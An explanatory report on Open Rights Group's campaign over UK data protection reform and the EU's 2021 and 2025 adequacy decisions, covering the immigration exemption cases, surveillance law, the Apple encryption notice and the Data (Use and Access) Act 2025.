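# Open Rights Group's warnings on UK data protection reform and the EU adequacy decision

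## How EU adequacy works and what the EU decided about the UK in 2021

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British non-profit that campaigns for privacy and other digital rights, and a member of the network European Digital Rights. For several years it has warned that the UK could lose its "adequacy decisions" if it departs from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These decisions are the European Commission findings that let personal data move from the EU to the UK without extra safeguards. ORG has also gone to court over British data law, and one of its cases changed what the adequacy decisions covered in 2021.

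### The test and the procedure

The GDPR restricts the sending of personal data outside the EU so that people keep their protection when their data leaves. The simplest way to permit transfers is Article 45, which lets the Commission find that a non-EU country protects personal data adequately. Companies and public bodies in the EU can then send data there without further authorisation. The Commission must first examine the country's whole legal order, including the rules for the businesses and bodies that receive the data and the limits on access by police, intelligence services and other public authorities.

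For an adequacy decision, a country's data protection has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Schrems I* (2015) that the protection need not be identical, and that a country may use different means as long as they work in practice. The Commission restated this in its GDPR decision on the UK, *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2021* (2021). It assesses whether the foreign system "as a whole" delivers the required level of protection, through the substance of people's rights and through supervision and enforcement.

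This leaves a good deal to judgement. A country can drop a rule that the EU keeps and still pass if something else has the same effect, but it can also fail with every rule in place if nobody enforces them. Much of the later disagreement between ORG and the Commission is about how much one weakened rule should count against a system that otherwise looks much like the EU's.

The Commission drafts the decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, then gives a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states must approve the text before the Commission can adopt it. The European Parliament can object and pass resolutions, but its consent is not necessary. According to the Commission's press release, *Data protection* (2021), the process for the UK took a little over four months, from the drafts on 19 February 2021, through the EDPB's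 opinion on 13 April, to adoption on 28 June.

### What firms must do without a decision

Exporters can still send data to a country without an adequacy decision, but they need another legal basis. Most use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved model terms that the sender and recipient both sign. Large groups can adopt binding corporate rules for transfers between their own companies. Exporters also have to check whether the destination country's law would weaken the protections in the contract.

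*The cost of data inadequacy* (2020), by the New Economics Foundation think tank and the UCL European Institute, estimated that this would cost UK firms between £1 billion and £1.6 billion in compliance. The estimated average cost per affected business was £3,000 for micro firms, £10,000 for small firms, £19,555 for medium firms and £162,790 for large firms.

The notes to the accompanying press release, *UK companies could face new costs up to £1.6bn* (2020), explain the model. The researchers calculated the cost per firm by adding the cost of mapping its data to the cost of legal work. They based the first on the Commission's costings for data protection impact assessments. They based the second on interviews with experts, and put it at £2,000 for a micro firm and up to £100,000 for a large one. To count the firms, they used official figures on businesses that took website orders from the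 EU, and the EU's share of exports in each sector. They left out the sectors that use the least data and added finance and insurance by hand. They assumed that every affected firm would comply and that UK companies would bear between 50% and 75% of the total, which is why the estimate is a range.

Legal fees make up half to two-thirds of the cost per firm, so the total depends heavily on what the interviewees thought lawyers would charge. The assumption of full compliance probably raises the total, but the model leaves out lost trade, lost investment and firms that relocate. The researchers thought their figure relatively conservative, though they also wrote that the loss of adequacy would be "far from economic armageddon". Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, called the economic and social cost "enormous" in the same press release.

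### How a court can end a decision

An adequacy decision binds the authorities of every member state until it expires, the Commission withdraws it or an EU court strikes it down. Even a data protection regulator that doubts British standards must follow it.

A challenger can bring an adequacy decision before the EU courts in two ways. One is an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the two courts, but the deadline is short and the rules on who may sue are strict. The other is to complain to a national regulator or bring a claim in a national court. If the national judges share the challenger's doubts, they can refer the validity of the decision to the Court of Justice, even years after the Commission adopted it. The GDPR requires member states to give their regulators a way to bring such doubts before a court.

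The Court of Justice has twice invalidated arrangements with the United States, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. It struck down the Safe Harbor framework in *Schrems I* and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in *Schrems II* in 2020, because American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress. The Irish High Court referred both cases to the Court of Justice.

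Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, directly in the EU's General Court. He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the US court that reviews complaints lacked independence, and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the action on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed on 31 October. He was still waiting for a ruling in mid-November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Schrems, meanwhile, was preparing a new case.

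*Schrems I* and *Schrems II* show that the Court will overrule the Commission even when a great deal of trade depends on the decision. But both cases were mainly about state surveillance, so they are weaker precedents for challenging an adequacy decision over ordinary data protection rules, the subject of most of ORG's later warnings.

### The two decisions of June 2021

The Commission adopted two adequacy decisions on the UK on 28 June 2021, two days before the temporary arrangement that had kept data flowing after Brexit ran out. One, under the GDPR, covers general transfers by businesses and public bodies. The other, under the Law Enforcement Directive, lets police and criminal justice authorities in the EU send data to their British counterparts.

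The finding was not hard to make on substance, because the UK had copied the GDPR into its own law as the "UK GDPR" with mostly technical changes. The European Commission found that the UK rules closely mirrored the EU's in many respects. It also gave weight to the UK's continued adherence to the European Convention on Human Rights.

Both decisions carried a sunset clause, under which they would lapse on 27 June 2025 unless the Commission extended them. No earlier adequacy decision had one. The Commission was worried about how British law might change, since the UK was now free to set its own data protection rules outside EU law. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, said when she announced the decisions that "if anything changes on the UK side, we will intervene".

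The Commission can suspend, repeal or narrow an adequacy decision at any time, normally after giving the country up to three months to fix the problem. An ordinary decision continues until someone acts to end it, but the sunset clause meant the UK's would expire unless the Commission reviewed UK data protection and found it still adequate. This gave ORG a fixed date to campaign towards, and Parliament considered both the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 before that date.

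### The immigration exemption

The GDPR decision had one gap because of a case ORG brought with the3million, a campaign group for EU citizens in the UK.

The Data Protection Act 2018 contained an exemption of a kind new to British law. It let anyone who held personal data set aside certain rights where respecting them "would be likely to prejudice" effective immigration control. These included the rights to be informed about the use of one's data, to get a copy of it, to have it erased and to object to its use. The exemption did not cover the right to correct errors, but people who cannot see their file will struggle to know what needs correcting. The Act did not define "effective immigration control". ORG's *The operation of the UK’s Immigration Exemption* (2021), a submission to the Commission and the EDPB, reports that a minister described the phrase as a "wraparound term".

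Ministers gave the example of a suspected overstayer who asks for their data, learns that officials are planning a removal, and disappears. Critics in Parliament replied that overstaying was a criminal offence, so the existing crime exemptions already covered it. ORG added that the government never produced a real case. It was more worried about mistakes by the Home Office, the interior ministry, because people often discover these by requesting their own data.

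The Home Office applied the exemption in 14,027 of the 19,305 responses it sent to such requests between January and 1 December 2020, or 72.6%, according to its answer to a freedom of information request. This figure does not show how much officials withheld from each person, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance to the Commission that it needed the exemption in a "relatively limited number of circumstances". By May 2020, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had received only three complaints about the Home Office's use of the exemption. This is weak evidence that people were content, because the Home Office had admitted that it previously did not tell them when it applied the exemption.

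ORG and the3million lost in the High Court in October 2019. The judge held that the government did not have to prove that the exemption was strictly necessary, because it did not itself interfere with anyone's rights and only permitted others to do so. The Commission relied on this judgment in its draft adequacy decision of February 2021. In a submission dated 3 March, ORG argued that the judge had misread EU case law, and asked the Commission to withhold adequacy unless the UK removed or reformed the exemption.

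The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment on 26 May 2021. It relied on Article 23 of the GDPR, which allows a state to restrict data rights for important public purposes but requires the restricting law to contain specific provisions on matters such as safeguards against abuse. Knight (2021), who appeared for the ICO in the case, summarises the court as holding that these requirements add something of substance and that the legislative measure itself must meet them. The judges accepted that immigration control could in principle justify restrictions, but the exemption contained none of the required provisions.

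A month later the Commission adopted its decision but excluded data sent for UK immigration control and any other data to which the exemption could apply. It had been ready to accept the exemption until a British court found it unlawful, and it cited that judgment as the reason for the exclusion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission adopts final UK adequacy decisions* identifies the exclusion as the one substantial change from the February drafts. ORG did not get the refusal it had asked for, and most commercial data flowed as before. Exporters could also still send the excluded data under other mechanisms, such as standard contractual clauses.

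The judges could do this because they could compare the exemption with a separate text, Article 23. That is harder when Parliament rewrites the UK GDPR itself, as it did in the Data (Use and Access) Act.

The government needed two attempts to repair the exemption. The Court of Appeal suspended its ruling until 31 January 2022 to allow time for new legislation, and ministers made regulations that confined the exemption to the Home Secretary's department and required a published policy on its use. ORG and the3million sued again and won in the High Court. On 11 December 2023 the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal and held that the revised exemption still did not comply with Article 23 (Monckton Chambers, *Second Court of Appeal victory in immigration exemption challenge*, 2023).

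Further regulations followed in 2024, and the safeguards are now in the Act. Officials must decide case by case, separately for each right and afresh each time. They must weigh the person's rights and any vulnerability, keep a record, and tell the person that they have used the exemption unless doing so would defeat its purpose. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), which renewed the GDPR decision until December 2031, found these conditions "very similar" to those in EU law and ended the exclusion. Mc Cullagh points out in *EU–UK Data Adequacy Decisions Renewed* that the EDPB still wants the Commission to monitor how the exemption works in practice. The records that officials must now keep should at least show whether the Home Office still applies the exemption to seven requests in ten.

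## From the first reform proposals to the letter of June 2025

The British government began work on changing its copy of the GDPR soon after the Commission approved it. In September 2021 Boris Johnson's government opened a consultation called "Data: a new direction", which led to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) in July 2022. Ministers replaced it with a revised version in March 2023. That version was still in the House of Lords when Rishi Sunak called a general election in May 2024, and it never became law. The new Labour government introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill) on 23 October 2024.

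### What Labour dropped and what it kept

Labour left out several contested parts of the DPDI Bill. That bill would have narrowed the definition of personal data, leaving information outside the definition without protection. It would also have let ministers set strategic priorities for the ICO, made it easier for organisations to refuse people's requests for their own data, and ended the duty on some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Another clause would have abolished the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of DNA, fingerprints and public cameras. The EDPB later welcomed the end of that plan in its opinion on the renewal of adequacy, *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025).

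Labour kept much of the rest, including looser rules on automated decisions, a new test for sending data abroad, a board-led regulator in place of the ICO, and wide powers for ministers to amend the law by regulations. It also revived a Conservative plan to make banks give officials information about benefit claimants' accounts, but put it in a separate bill.

In Open Rights Group's June 2025 statement *UK Privacy Erosion Sparks EU Civil Society Call to Review Data Deal*, its policy officer Mariano delli Santi traced the reform to "a Brexit government" that wanted to move the UK away from Europe. He accused Labour of "recycling failed Brexit policies" while it was trying to repair relations with the EU, and called the possible loss of adequacy "a costly self inflicted wound". The EDPB described the same history more mildly, saying the UK had intended to diverge from EU law but in the end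 enacted limited changes. Delli Santi was right about where most of the bill came from, but Labour had dropped some of the parts most likely to cause trouble in Brussels, above all the definition of personal data and the ministers' priorities for the regulator.

The government's position hardly changed between the two bills. In its June 2022 consultation response, the Conservative government argued that adequacy does not require a country to have the same rules as the EU, so the UK could reform its law and keep the free flow of data. Labour ministers and their department repeatedly said that they had drafted the DUA Bill with adequacy in mind, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission should rescind UK data adequacy*. The rules indeed need not be the same, since the legal test is essential equivalence, but a particular change could still go too far.

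### The six-month extension

The DUA Bill created a timing problem for the Commission. The adequacy decisions would lapse on 27 June 2025, and nobody expected Parliament to finish with the bill before late spring. An assessment of British law before then would have covered rules that were about to change.

On 18 March 2025 the Commission proposed to extend both decisions by six months, to 27 December. The EDPB accepted this on 5 May in *Opinion 06/2025 regarding the extension of the European Commission Implementing Decisions* (2025). The opinion expressly did not assess whether UK data protection was still adequate. The EDPB described the extension as exceptional, said that it should not "in principle" be extended again, and reminded the Commission of its duty to monitor the UK in the meantime. The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June. Five days later the Commission extended the GDPR decision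 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1226* (2025), saying that it needed "a stable legal framework" to assess.

The European Parliament's research service had also covered the subject that March, in a paper called *Navigating challenges to UK data adequacy*. Campaigners soon said that the service, law firms and British parliamentarians had pointed out that the bill would weaken data protection.

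### The letter to Commissioner McGrath

They did so in a letter of 3 June 2025 to Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for data protection. ORG, EDRi and Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, coordinated the letter, according to Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk*. Statewatch and Computer Weekly both counted seven organisations behind it, but the text Statewatch published, *Urgent Concerns Regarding the EU-UK Adequacy Decisions*, has eight signatories: EDRi, Statewatch, Electronic Frontier Norway, Access Now, Politiscope, Privacy International, IT-Pol Denmark and the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz. ORG did not sign under its own name, although it belongs to EDRi. The letter cites ORG's briefing on the DUA Bill in its footnotes to support the complaint about ministers' powers.

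The signatories asked the Commission to do four things:

1. Re-evaluate the UK's adequacy in light of its recent and planned changes to the law.
2. Run a transparent process that takes the concerns of civil society seriously.
3. Enforce adequacy decisions rigorously, and suspend or withdraw them where necessary.
4. Apply the same principles to every country with an adequacy decision, including the United States.

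The groups wanted a fresh assessment of adequacy, with withdrawal as a possible result. Computer Weekly's headline went further, describing them as calling on the Commission to "rescind" adequacy.

They argued mainly that the Court of Justice might strike down the decisions if the Commission did not act first. They added that this would disrupt the EU-UK trade agreement, the Windsor Framework for Northern Ireland and British participation in the Horizon Europe research programme, though they did not explain how. They also feared that if the UK could weaken its law and keep adequacy, other countries would expect the same, and EU firms would have to compete with firms under lighter rules. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, told Computer Weekly that renewal despite clear divergence would signal "that data protection is negotiable when trade or geopolitics are at stake".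 EDRi's *UK data adequacy under scrutiny* also warned that a lenient decision on the UK would encourage the EU's own plans to "simplify" the GDPR.

The groups' argument against the extension was weaker. They wrote that the EDPB had said the Commission should not prolong it, but left out the words "in principle". They also argued that the Commission must not grant the extension unless British law gave equivalent protection, although elsewhere in the letter they treated it as already granted. The DUA Bill was a poor reason to refuse six more months, because the Commission proposed the extension so that it could examine the bill once Parliament had finished. The laws that Parliament had already passed, which take up much of the letter's annex, would have been a better reason.

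The annex has seven parts. Two deal mainly with the DUA Bill's rules on automated decisions, transfers and ministers' powers, and with the independence of the ICO. Another covers two further bills. The signatories warned that the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill would compel the sharing of border and customs data with the intelligence services. They also objected that the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill, to which Labour had moved the bank account powers, would let ministers demand account information without evidence of wrongdoing, and that officials could then use algorithms to scan it for suspects. The other four parts concern laws and practices that already existed in June 2025.

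### The loss of EU law's priority

The first of these was the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023. After Brexit, EU-derived law such as the UK GDPR still prevailed over some domestic law, and UK courts read it in line with EU principles. The 2023 Act ended this special status.

ORG had a particular interest in the change because it had relied on Article 23 of the UK GDPR to win its challenges to the immigration exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018. The signatories suggested that the other exemptions in the Act might be unlawful for similar reasons, but that Article 23 no longer offered a reliable way to correct them.

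The European Commission answered in the renewed decision that data protection law still overrides most other legislation. The DUA Act requires courts to presume that any new power or duty to process personal data is subject to data protection law, unless Parliament expressly provides otherwise. British courts must still follow the Court of Justice's older case law when interpreting the parts of the UK GDPR that Parliament has not modified.

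This is a good answer about new legislation, but it does not address the signatories' point about the 2018 Act. The Commission explained that the override does not apply to that Act's restrictions on people's rights. The EDPB understood this to mean that some provisions of the Act take precedence over the UK GDPR, and considered the implications uncertain. If that reading is correct, a case like ORG's would be harder to win today. The EDPB also called the 2023 Act "a significant change in the UK legal order". Five months earlier, when it accepted the extension, it had repeated without objection the Commission's view that the British framework had undergone no major changes.

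### Surveillance law

Surveillance could be the most dangerous subject for the adequacy decisions, since it was the reason both Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield were struck down. The signatories argued that British surveillance law had become worse since 2021. That year, the Commission had relied partly on a UN expert's 2018 observation that British security officials understood privacy to be a primary consideration. The groups thought the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 had made this observation out of date. ORG had published a joint briefing on the bill in January 2024.

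Their clearest example was a new regime for "bulk personal datasets", which are collections of data about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. Under the original rules, an agency needs a warrant to keep and examine such a dataset. A minister must issue the warrant, and an independent judge called a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Both consider whether it is necessary and proportionate.

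The 2024 Act created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". The head of the agency, or someone acting for them, can authorise these datasets without a minister's approval. They decide whether a dataset qualifies based on all the circumstances, such as the nature of the data, how widely known it is, and whether the people concerned made it public or agreed to its publication. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews only whether the dataset belongs in this class. The agency can also obtain approval for a whole category, and then does not need a judge's approval for each dataset in it.

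The EDPB found the Commission's draft "incomplete" on this point. The draft gave the impression that the old warrants still applied to all bulk datasets, and the EDPB pointed out that authorisation by an agency head is not a warrant. It wanted either prior approval by an independent authority or systematic review afterwards by a court or similar body with binding powers.

The European Commission corrected the text in its final decision to say that the warrant requirement remains only for the more sensitive datasets. It also described the lighter procedure step by step, citing the Judicial Commissioner's approval, annual reports to the minister and to a parliamentary committee, and regular inspections. Judges check the classification of the datasets, but not whether the agency needs the data. The reports and inspections do not obviously amount to the binding review that the EDPB described.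 The Commission said it would monitor the new regime in particular, which suggests that it too had some concerns.

The UK is in a stronger position on redress than the United States was. It remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and people can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for surveillance cases. The Commission noted that the Tribunal received more than 400 cases in 2023, over twice as many as in 2017, and had ruled against several police forces, MI5 and the Home Secretary. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people anywhere in the world can bring claims before it about bulk interception that a British public body carried out in the UK. This matters for adequacy because most of the people whose data the decision covers live outside the UK.

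US authorities can also order service providers in the UK to hand over data, which may include data that came from the EU, under a UK-US agreement in force since October 2022. The Commission relied on safeguards taken from an EU-US agreement and on British assurances that people could seek redress against the US Department of Justice. The EDPB welcomed these clarifications but identified two gaps. People in the EU who are not EU citizens cannot use the main American statute on redress, and the UK-US agreement's limits on whom each side may target protect people in the UK and the US but not those in the EU.

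### The secret notice to Apple

The signatories' most prominent example was an order to Apple. Apple offers an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts most of what a customer stores in its iCloud service with keys that only the customer's devices hold, so Apple cannot read this data even if it receives a warrant.

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice requires a company to remain able to help when a warrant arrives, which can include being able to remove its own encryption. The notice does not itself permit surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. The company may ask for a review, which involves a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner, and may then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It must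 not disclose the notice without permission. Apple withdrew the setting from new British users and went to the Tribunal.

The government tried to keep even the existence of the case secret. The Tribunal refused on 7 April 2025, and ORG and two other campaign groups welcomed the ruling (Index on Censorship, *UK court rejects Home Office bid to hear Apple encryption case*, 2025).

In the letter two months later, the groups argued that a notice of this kind makes everyone less secure, and that the government had reportedly aimed this one at iCloud users worldwide. Some of their legal claims were too broad. They complained of "the absence of meaningful judicial oversight", although a judge takes part in the review and Apple was already before a tribunal. They listed the removal of encryption among the new powers of the 2024 Act, although the power used against Apple dates from 2016. They also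 said that the European Court of Human Rights had found mandatory backdoors incompatible with the right to private life, citing *Podchasov v Russia* (2024). In that case, which concerned Russian law, the court held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for all users. A British court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to this notice.

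Even so, the EDPB addressed the main point. It cited the same judgment and wrote that notices of this kind "create systemic vulnerabilities". It accepted that the power had existed when the Commission approved the UK in 2021. But this seemed to be the first known use of the power for such a purpose, and the GDPR requires the Commission to look at how a country applies its laws. The EDPB "would have expected" the draft to address the matter, and rejected the idea that the case was only media speculation, since the Tribunal had published a ruling on it.

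The Commission adopted the final decision two months later. Its account of British surveillance powers did not mention capability notices or encryption, and it did not explain the omission. It may have been reluctant to assess an order whose terms were secret, but it could at least have listed such notices among the matters to monitor, as the EDPB had suggested.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported a second notice. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the paper described it as aimed at British users. Apple's claim ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have their own claim against the system of secret notices.

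The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. The Tribunal rejected this position on 19 November 2026, in a judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), and confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple one. Courts normally accept a minister's view of what would damage national security, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the evidence in this case was thin. The Home Office maintained that officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, but newspapers had repeatedly quoted government sources about it. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused harm.

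The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. They expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and Keenan and Basri warn that crucial parts of it will take place in private. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government statement that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. The government compared this to a judge authorising the search of a home, and said that it never has direct access to a company's systems. The comparison fits the warrant better than the notice, because a warrant concerns a particular suspect, while the notice appears to have removed the option to turn on the stronger encryption for British customers in general.

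The ruling confirms that there is something to assess for adequacy, but how much it should count is less clear. The adequacy decision protects data that organisations send from the EU to the UK, so it may not cover photographs that someone in Paris keeps on iCloud. However, a notice limited to British users could still affect client files that a French company sends to a British firm, which then stores them on iCloud. Privacy International maintains in *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order to Apple* that the second notice has global effects despite its narrower aim.

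### Live facial recognition

The last part of the annex concerns live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The signatories argued that British police were using it without clear legal authority. They cited the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who in May 2023 had called oversight of police surveillance in public places incomplete and inconsistent. They also pointed to evidence that police had used facial recognition to search passport and immigration databases, and to an apparent conflict with the EU's AI Act.

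The adequacy test compares data protection, not compliance with the AI Act. The complaint about a missing legal basis is more relevant, because EU law requires clear rules when the state interferes with privacy. In the GDPR decision, the European Commission mentioned facial recognition only as a subject of published ICO guidance, and did not discuss it in its account of police powers. The EDPB did not raise live facial recognition in its comments on police oversight either, but it asked the Commission to look more closely at the role of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. It also observed that the ICO tends to respond to police breaches with reprimands.

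The searches of immigration databases are the part that most directly concerns EU citizens, many of whom have given their photographs to the Home Office. Since the GDPR decision now covers data sent for British immigration control, later police use of that data is more relevant to adequacy than it was at the time of the letter.

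## ORG's objections to the Commission's draft, and the answers

The European Commission published its draft renewal on 22 July 2025, a month after the DUA Act became law. ORG replied with two documents by its policy officer, both dated September 2025: a twelve-chapter legal study, delli Santi's *Analysis of the Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (2025), and a ten-page summary, delli Santi's *Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (2025). Neither is addressed to the Commission or the EDPB by name, and the summary is addressed to "all stakeholders". ORG's website files the full study under January 2026, so the public may not have seen it until after the Commission adopted the final decision in December.

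ORG wanted the UK to keep its adequacy status. It welcomed the draft's new sunset clause and the Commission's insistence that the UK stay in the European Convention on Human Rights. But delli Santi complained that the Commission had accepted most of the British government's arguments "at face value", which would leave the decision vulnerable to legal challenge. His first eight chapters cover the rules on using and transferring data, and the last four cover the regulator and the monitoring of British law.

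The EDPB adopted its opinion on 16 October. It welcomed "the continuing alignment" between the two systems and thought that most of the changes aimed to clarify the law and make compliance easier. It also asked the Commission to explain or monitor a long list of points. ORG had raised several of these, but British academics, lawyers and the ICO had made some of the same points earlier, so the EDPB may not have taken them from ORG.

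ORG's study has no chapter on some of the EDPB's concerns. For instance, British organisations now need only make "reasonable and proportionate" searches when people ask for their data, and EU law has no such general limit. The EDPB also objected that the draft did not mention a wider national security exemption for the police, which can lift most data protection principles and some of the regulator's powers. The European Commission covered the exemption in the final decision and was satisfied with the safeguards, because the police must consider each case separately and may use the exemption only as far as national security requires.

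### The legal foundations

The UK GDPR often refers to people's "fundamental rights and freedoms". The phrase used to mean EU rights, including the separate right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In Regulations 2023/1417, ministers changed the definition to rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects personal data only as part of the right to private life.

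Delli Santi argued that the Convention gives people less protection than the Charter. The Charter right covers every use of personal data, whether or not it intrudes on anyone's privacy, and it applies between private parties. The Convention mainly protects people against the state, though it also gives governments some duties to protect people from each other. The difference matters when the law weighs a person's rights against something else, for example when a company claims a legitimate interest in using data or assesses the risks of a project. David Erdos, a Cambridge legal scholar whom delli Santi quotes, expects that rights outside the Convention will now count "at most" as interests, and so weigh less against a company's economic interests.

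The Commission replied only that the Convention right to private life includes the protection of personal data. That is true, but it does not answer Erdos's point about weight. The EDPB noted the new definition without criticising it. The damage is probably limited, because the detailed rules of the UK GDPR still apply to all personal data, and delli Santi gives no example of a case decided differently because of the change.

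His other objection to the foundations, which the June letter had also raised, was that the UK GDPR no longer prevails over the exemptions in the Data Protection Act 2018. According to delli Santi, only the immigration exemption has the safeguards that the Court of Appeal required in the case ORG won. Eleonor Duhs, a data protection lawyer, told a House of Lords inquiry that someone challenging the adequacy decision could argue that only the immigration rules now meet the EU standard. Ministers can also create further exemptions under section 16 of the 2018 Act, and delli Santi believes that courts could not test these against Article 23 either.

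The Commission's draft stated that the DUA Act kept the British framework working "as immediately before" the Retained EU Law Act took effect. The corresponding recital in the final decision omits this claim. The Commission still found that the exemptions fit within Article 23, relying on its assessment from 2021, when British courts could still enforce Article 23 against them. It did not explain why that assessment still holds if courts have lost that power.

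The EDPB wanted a more detailed assessment of the 2023 Act. It also pointed to a provision, currently on hold, that would make it easier for the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court to depart from older EU case law.

### New grounds for using data

An organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to have a legitimate purpose, to need the data for it, and to check that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh theirs. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a separate ground called "recognised legitimate interests", in force since 5 February 2026, which drops the balancing test. Schedule 4 of the Act lists five conditions:

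- disclosure to a body that asks for the data to carry out a public task
- national security, public security and defence
- emergencies
- crime
- the safeguarding of vulnerable people

The Act also changed the rules on reusing data for a new purpose. An organisation normally has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between them, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and the safeguards. A new list, Annex 2, makes some purposes compatible automatically, including crime prevention, tax collection and compliance with a legal obligation. The organisation still needs a legal ground even when the purposes are compatible.

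Delli Santi objected that companies could now use data even where a person's rights should prevail, and that Annex 2 lacks the safeguards that Article 23 requires. EU law also permits reuse for public purposes such as crime prevention without the compatibility check, but only with the person's consent or under a law that is necessary and proportionate. According to the government's explanatory notes to the DUA Act, reuse under Annex 2 does not have to be authorised by any other law. A category as wide as "crime" is therefore harder to justify than a specific law, such as one on tax fraud.

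The Commission answered that both lists are closed and serve clear public interests. Public authorities cannot use the new ground for their own tasks. A company that collected data with consent can use Annex 2 only if it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again.

The EDPB did not object to the new ground itself and welcomed the clarity it gives. It asked the Commission to make clear that any use must still be necessary and proportionate, and the Commission did so in the final decision. The EDPB was more worried about voluntary disclosure to the authorities. A company that receives a request must consider what it needs to send, but may accept the authority's claim to need the data. The EDPB warned that police and intelligence agencies should not use voluntary disclosure to get around the limits on their compulsory powers. Its opinion has no section on the reuse of data.

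### Fraud detection and "commercial purposes"

A bank might suspect one of its customers of receiving money from scams and want to send the customer's name, account number and recent payments to the bank where the money went next.

Under the old rules, the bank could rely on legitimate interests. According to Professional Security's *Data protection law and sharing*, the ICO had advised that this ground could cover a bank reporting suspicious transactions to a digital platform. Preventing fraud was a legitimate purpose, but the bank had to ask whether sharing less data would be enough. It then had to weigh the benefit against the harm to a customer who might be innocent and might lose access to their money. Because it had collected the data to run an account, it also had to check that sharing it was compatible with that purpose.

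The bank can now use the crime condition, since "crime" includes fraud according to the explanatory notes. It must still show that the sharing is necessary and proportionate, but it can skip the compatibility check and, as the ICO's *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis* confirms, the balancing test. The customer keeps the right to object. If the data concerns a suspected offence, the bank needs a further legal condition, according to the ICO's *Sharing personal information when preventing, detecting and investigating scams and frauds*. If the second bank relies on the new ground, it cannot let software close the account without human involvement, because the Act bars significant automated decisions made on this basis.

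The first bank could probably share the data under either test. The change matters more when the suspicion is weak. For example, the balancing test might have stopped the bank from sharing the details of every customer who had paid several new people in one week. Without that test, the main obstacle is that the bank must show the sharing is necessary and proportionate.

The Commission wrote in both its draft and its final decision that companies cannot rely on either list for "commercial purposes". Delli Santi replied that a data broker could sell personal data to the police under the crime condition. The Commission is right that a company cannot use the condition simply to make money, for instance by selling data to advertisers, but the condition does not exclude companies that profit from preventing crime. The bank in the example would reduce its own losses, and the ICO's *Crime condition*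 gives the example of an insurer searching new claims for signs of fraud. ORG therefore has the better argument on the wording, although its broker would still have to show that the police needed the data.

Delli Santi also feared that ministers would add commercial purposes to the lists. Ministers may add a purpose only if they consider it necessary to protect one of the public interests in Article 23, but those interests include "an important economic or financial interest" of the UK. He thought this could cover "any commercial, economic or private interests". That is an overstatement, since few private interests are important to the whole country. He also thought a court would struggle to overrule a minister who only has to "consider" the condition met. This objection is stronger, because EU law requires that a restriction actually be necessary and proportionate. However, both Houses of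 Parliament must approve any addition, and for the new legal ground ministers must also take people's fundamental rights into account.

### Research

Organisations that use data for scientific research benefit from looser rules, so the definition of research matters. The EU GDPR explains the term in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. The DUA Act put a definition in the law itself. It covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not, and includes technological development. Only public health studies must be in the public interest. People can also consent to a whole area of research when its exact purposes are not yet known, as long as this is consistent with recognised ethical standards.

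The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* presents the definition as giving researchers more certainty. The Commission found it consistent with "the letter and the spirit" of the GDPR because it closely follows the recitals. Delli Santi accepted that the wording was similar, but argued that it has more force as a binding rule. He cited the Royal Society, which had warned that companies without ethical research practices could exploit the definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, feared that AI developers would describe ordinary product development as science and train their systems on data scraped from the internet.

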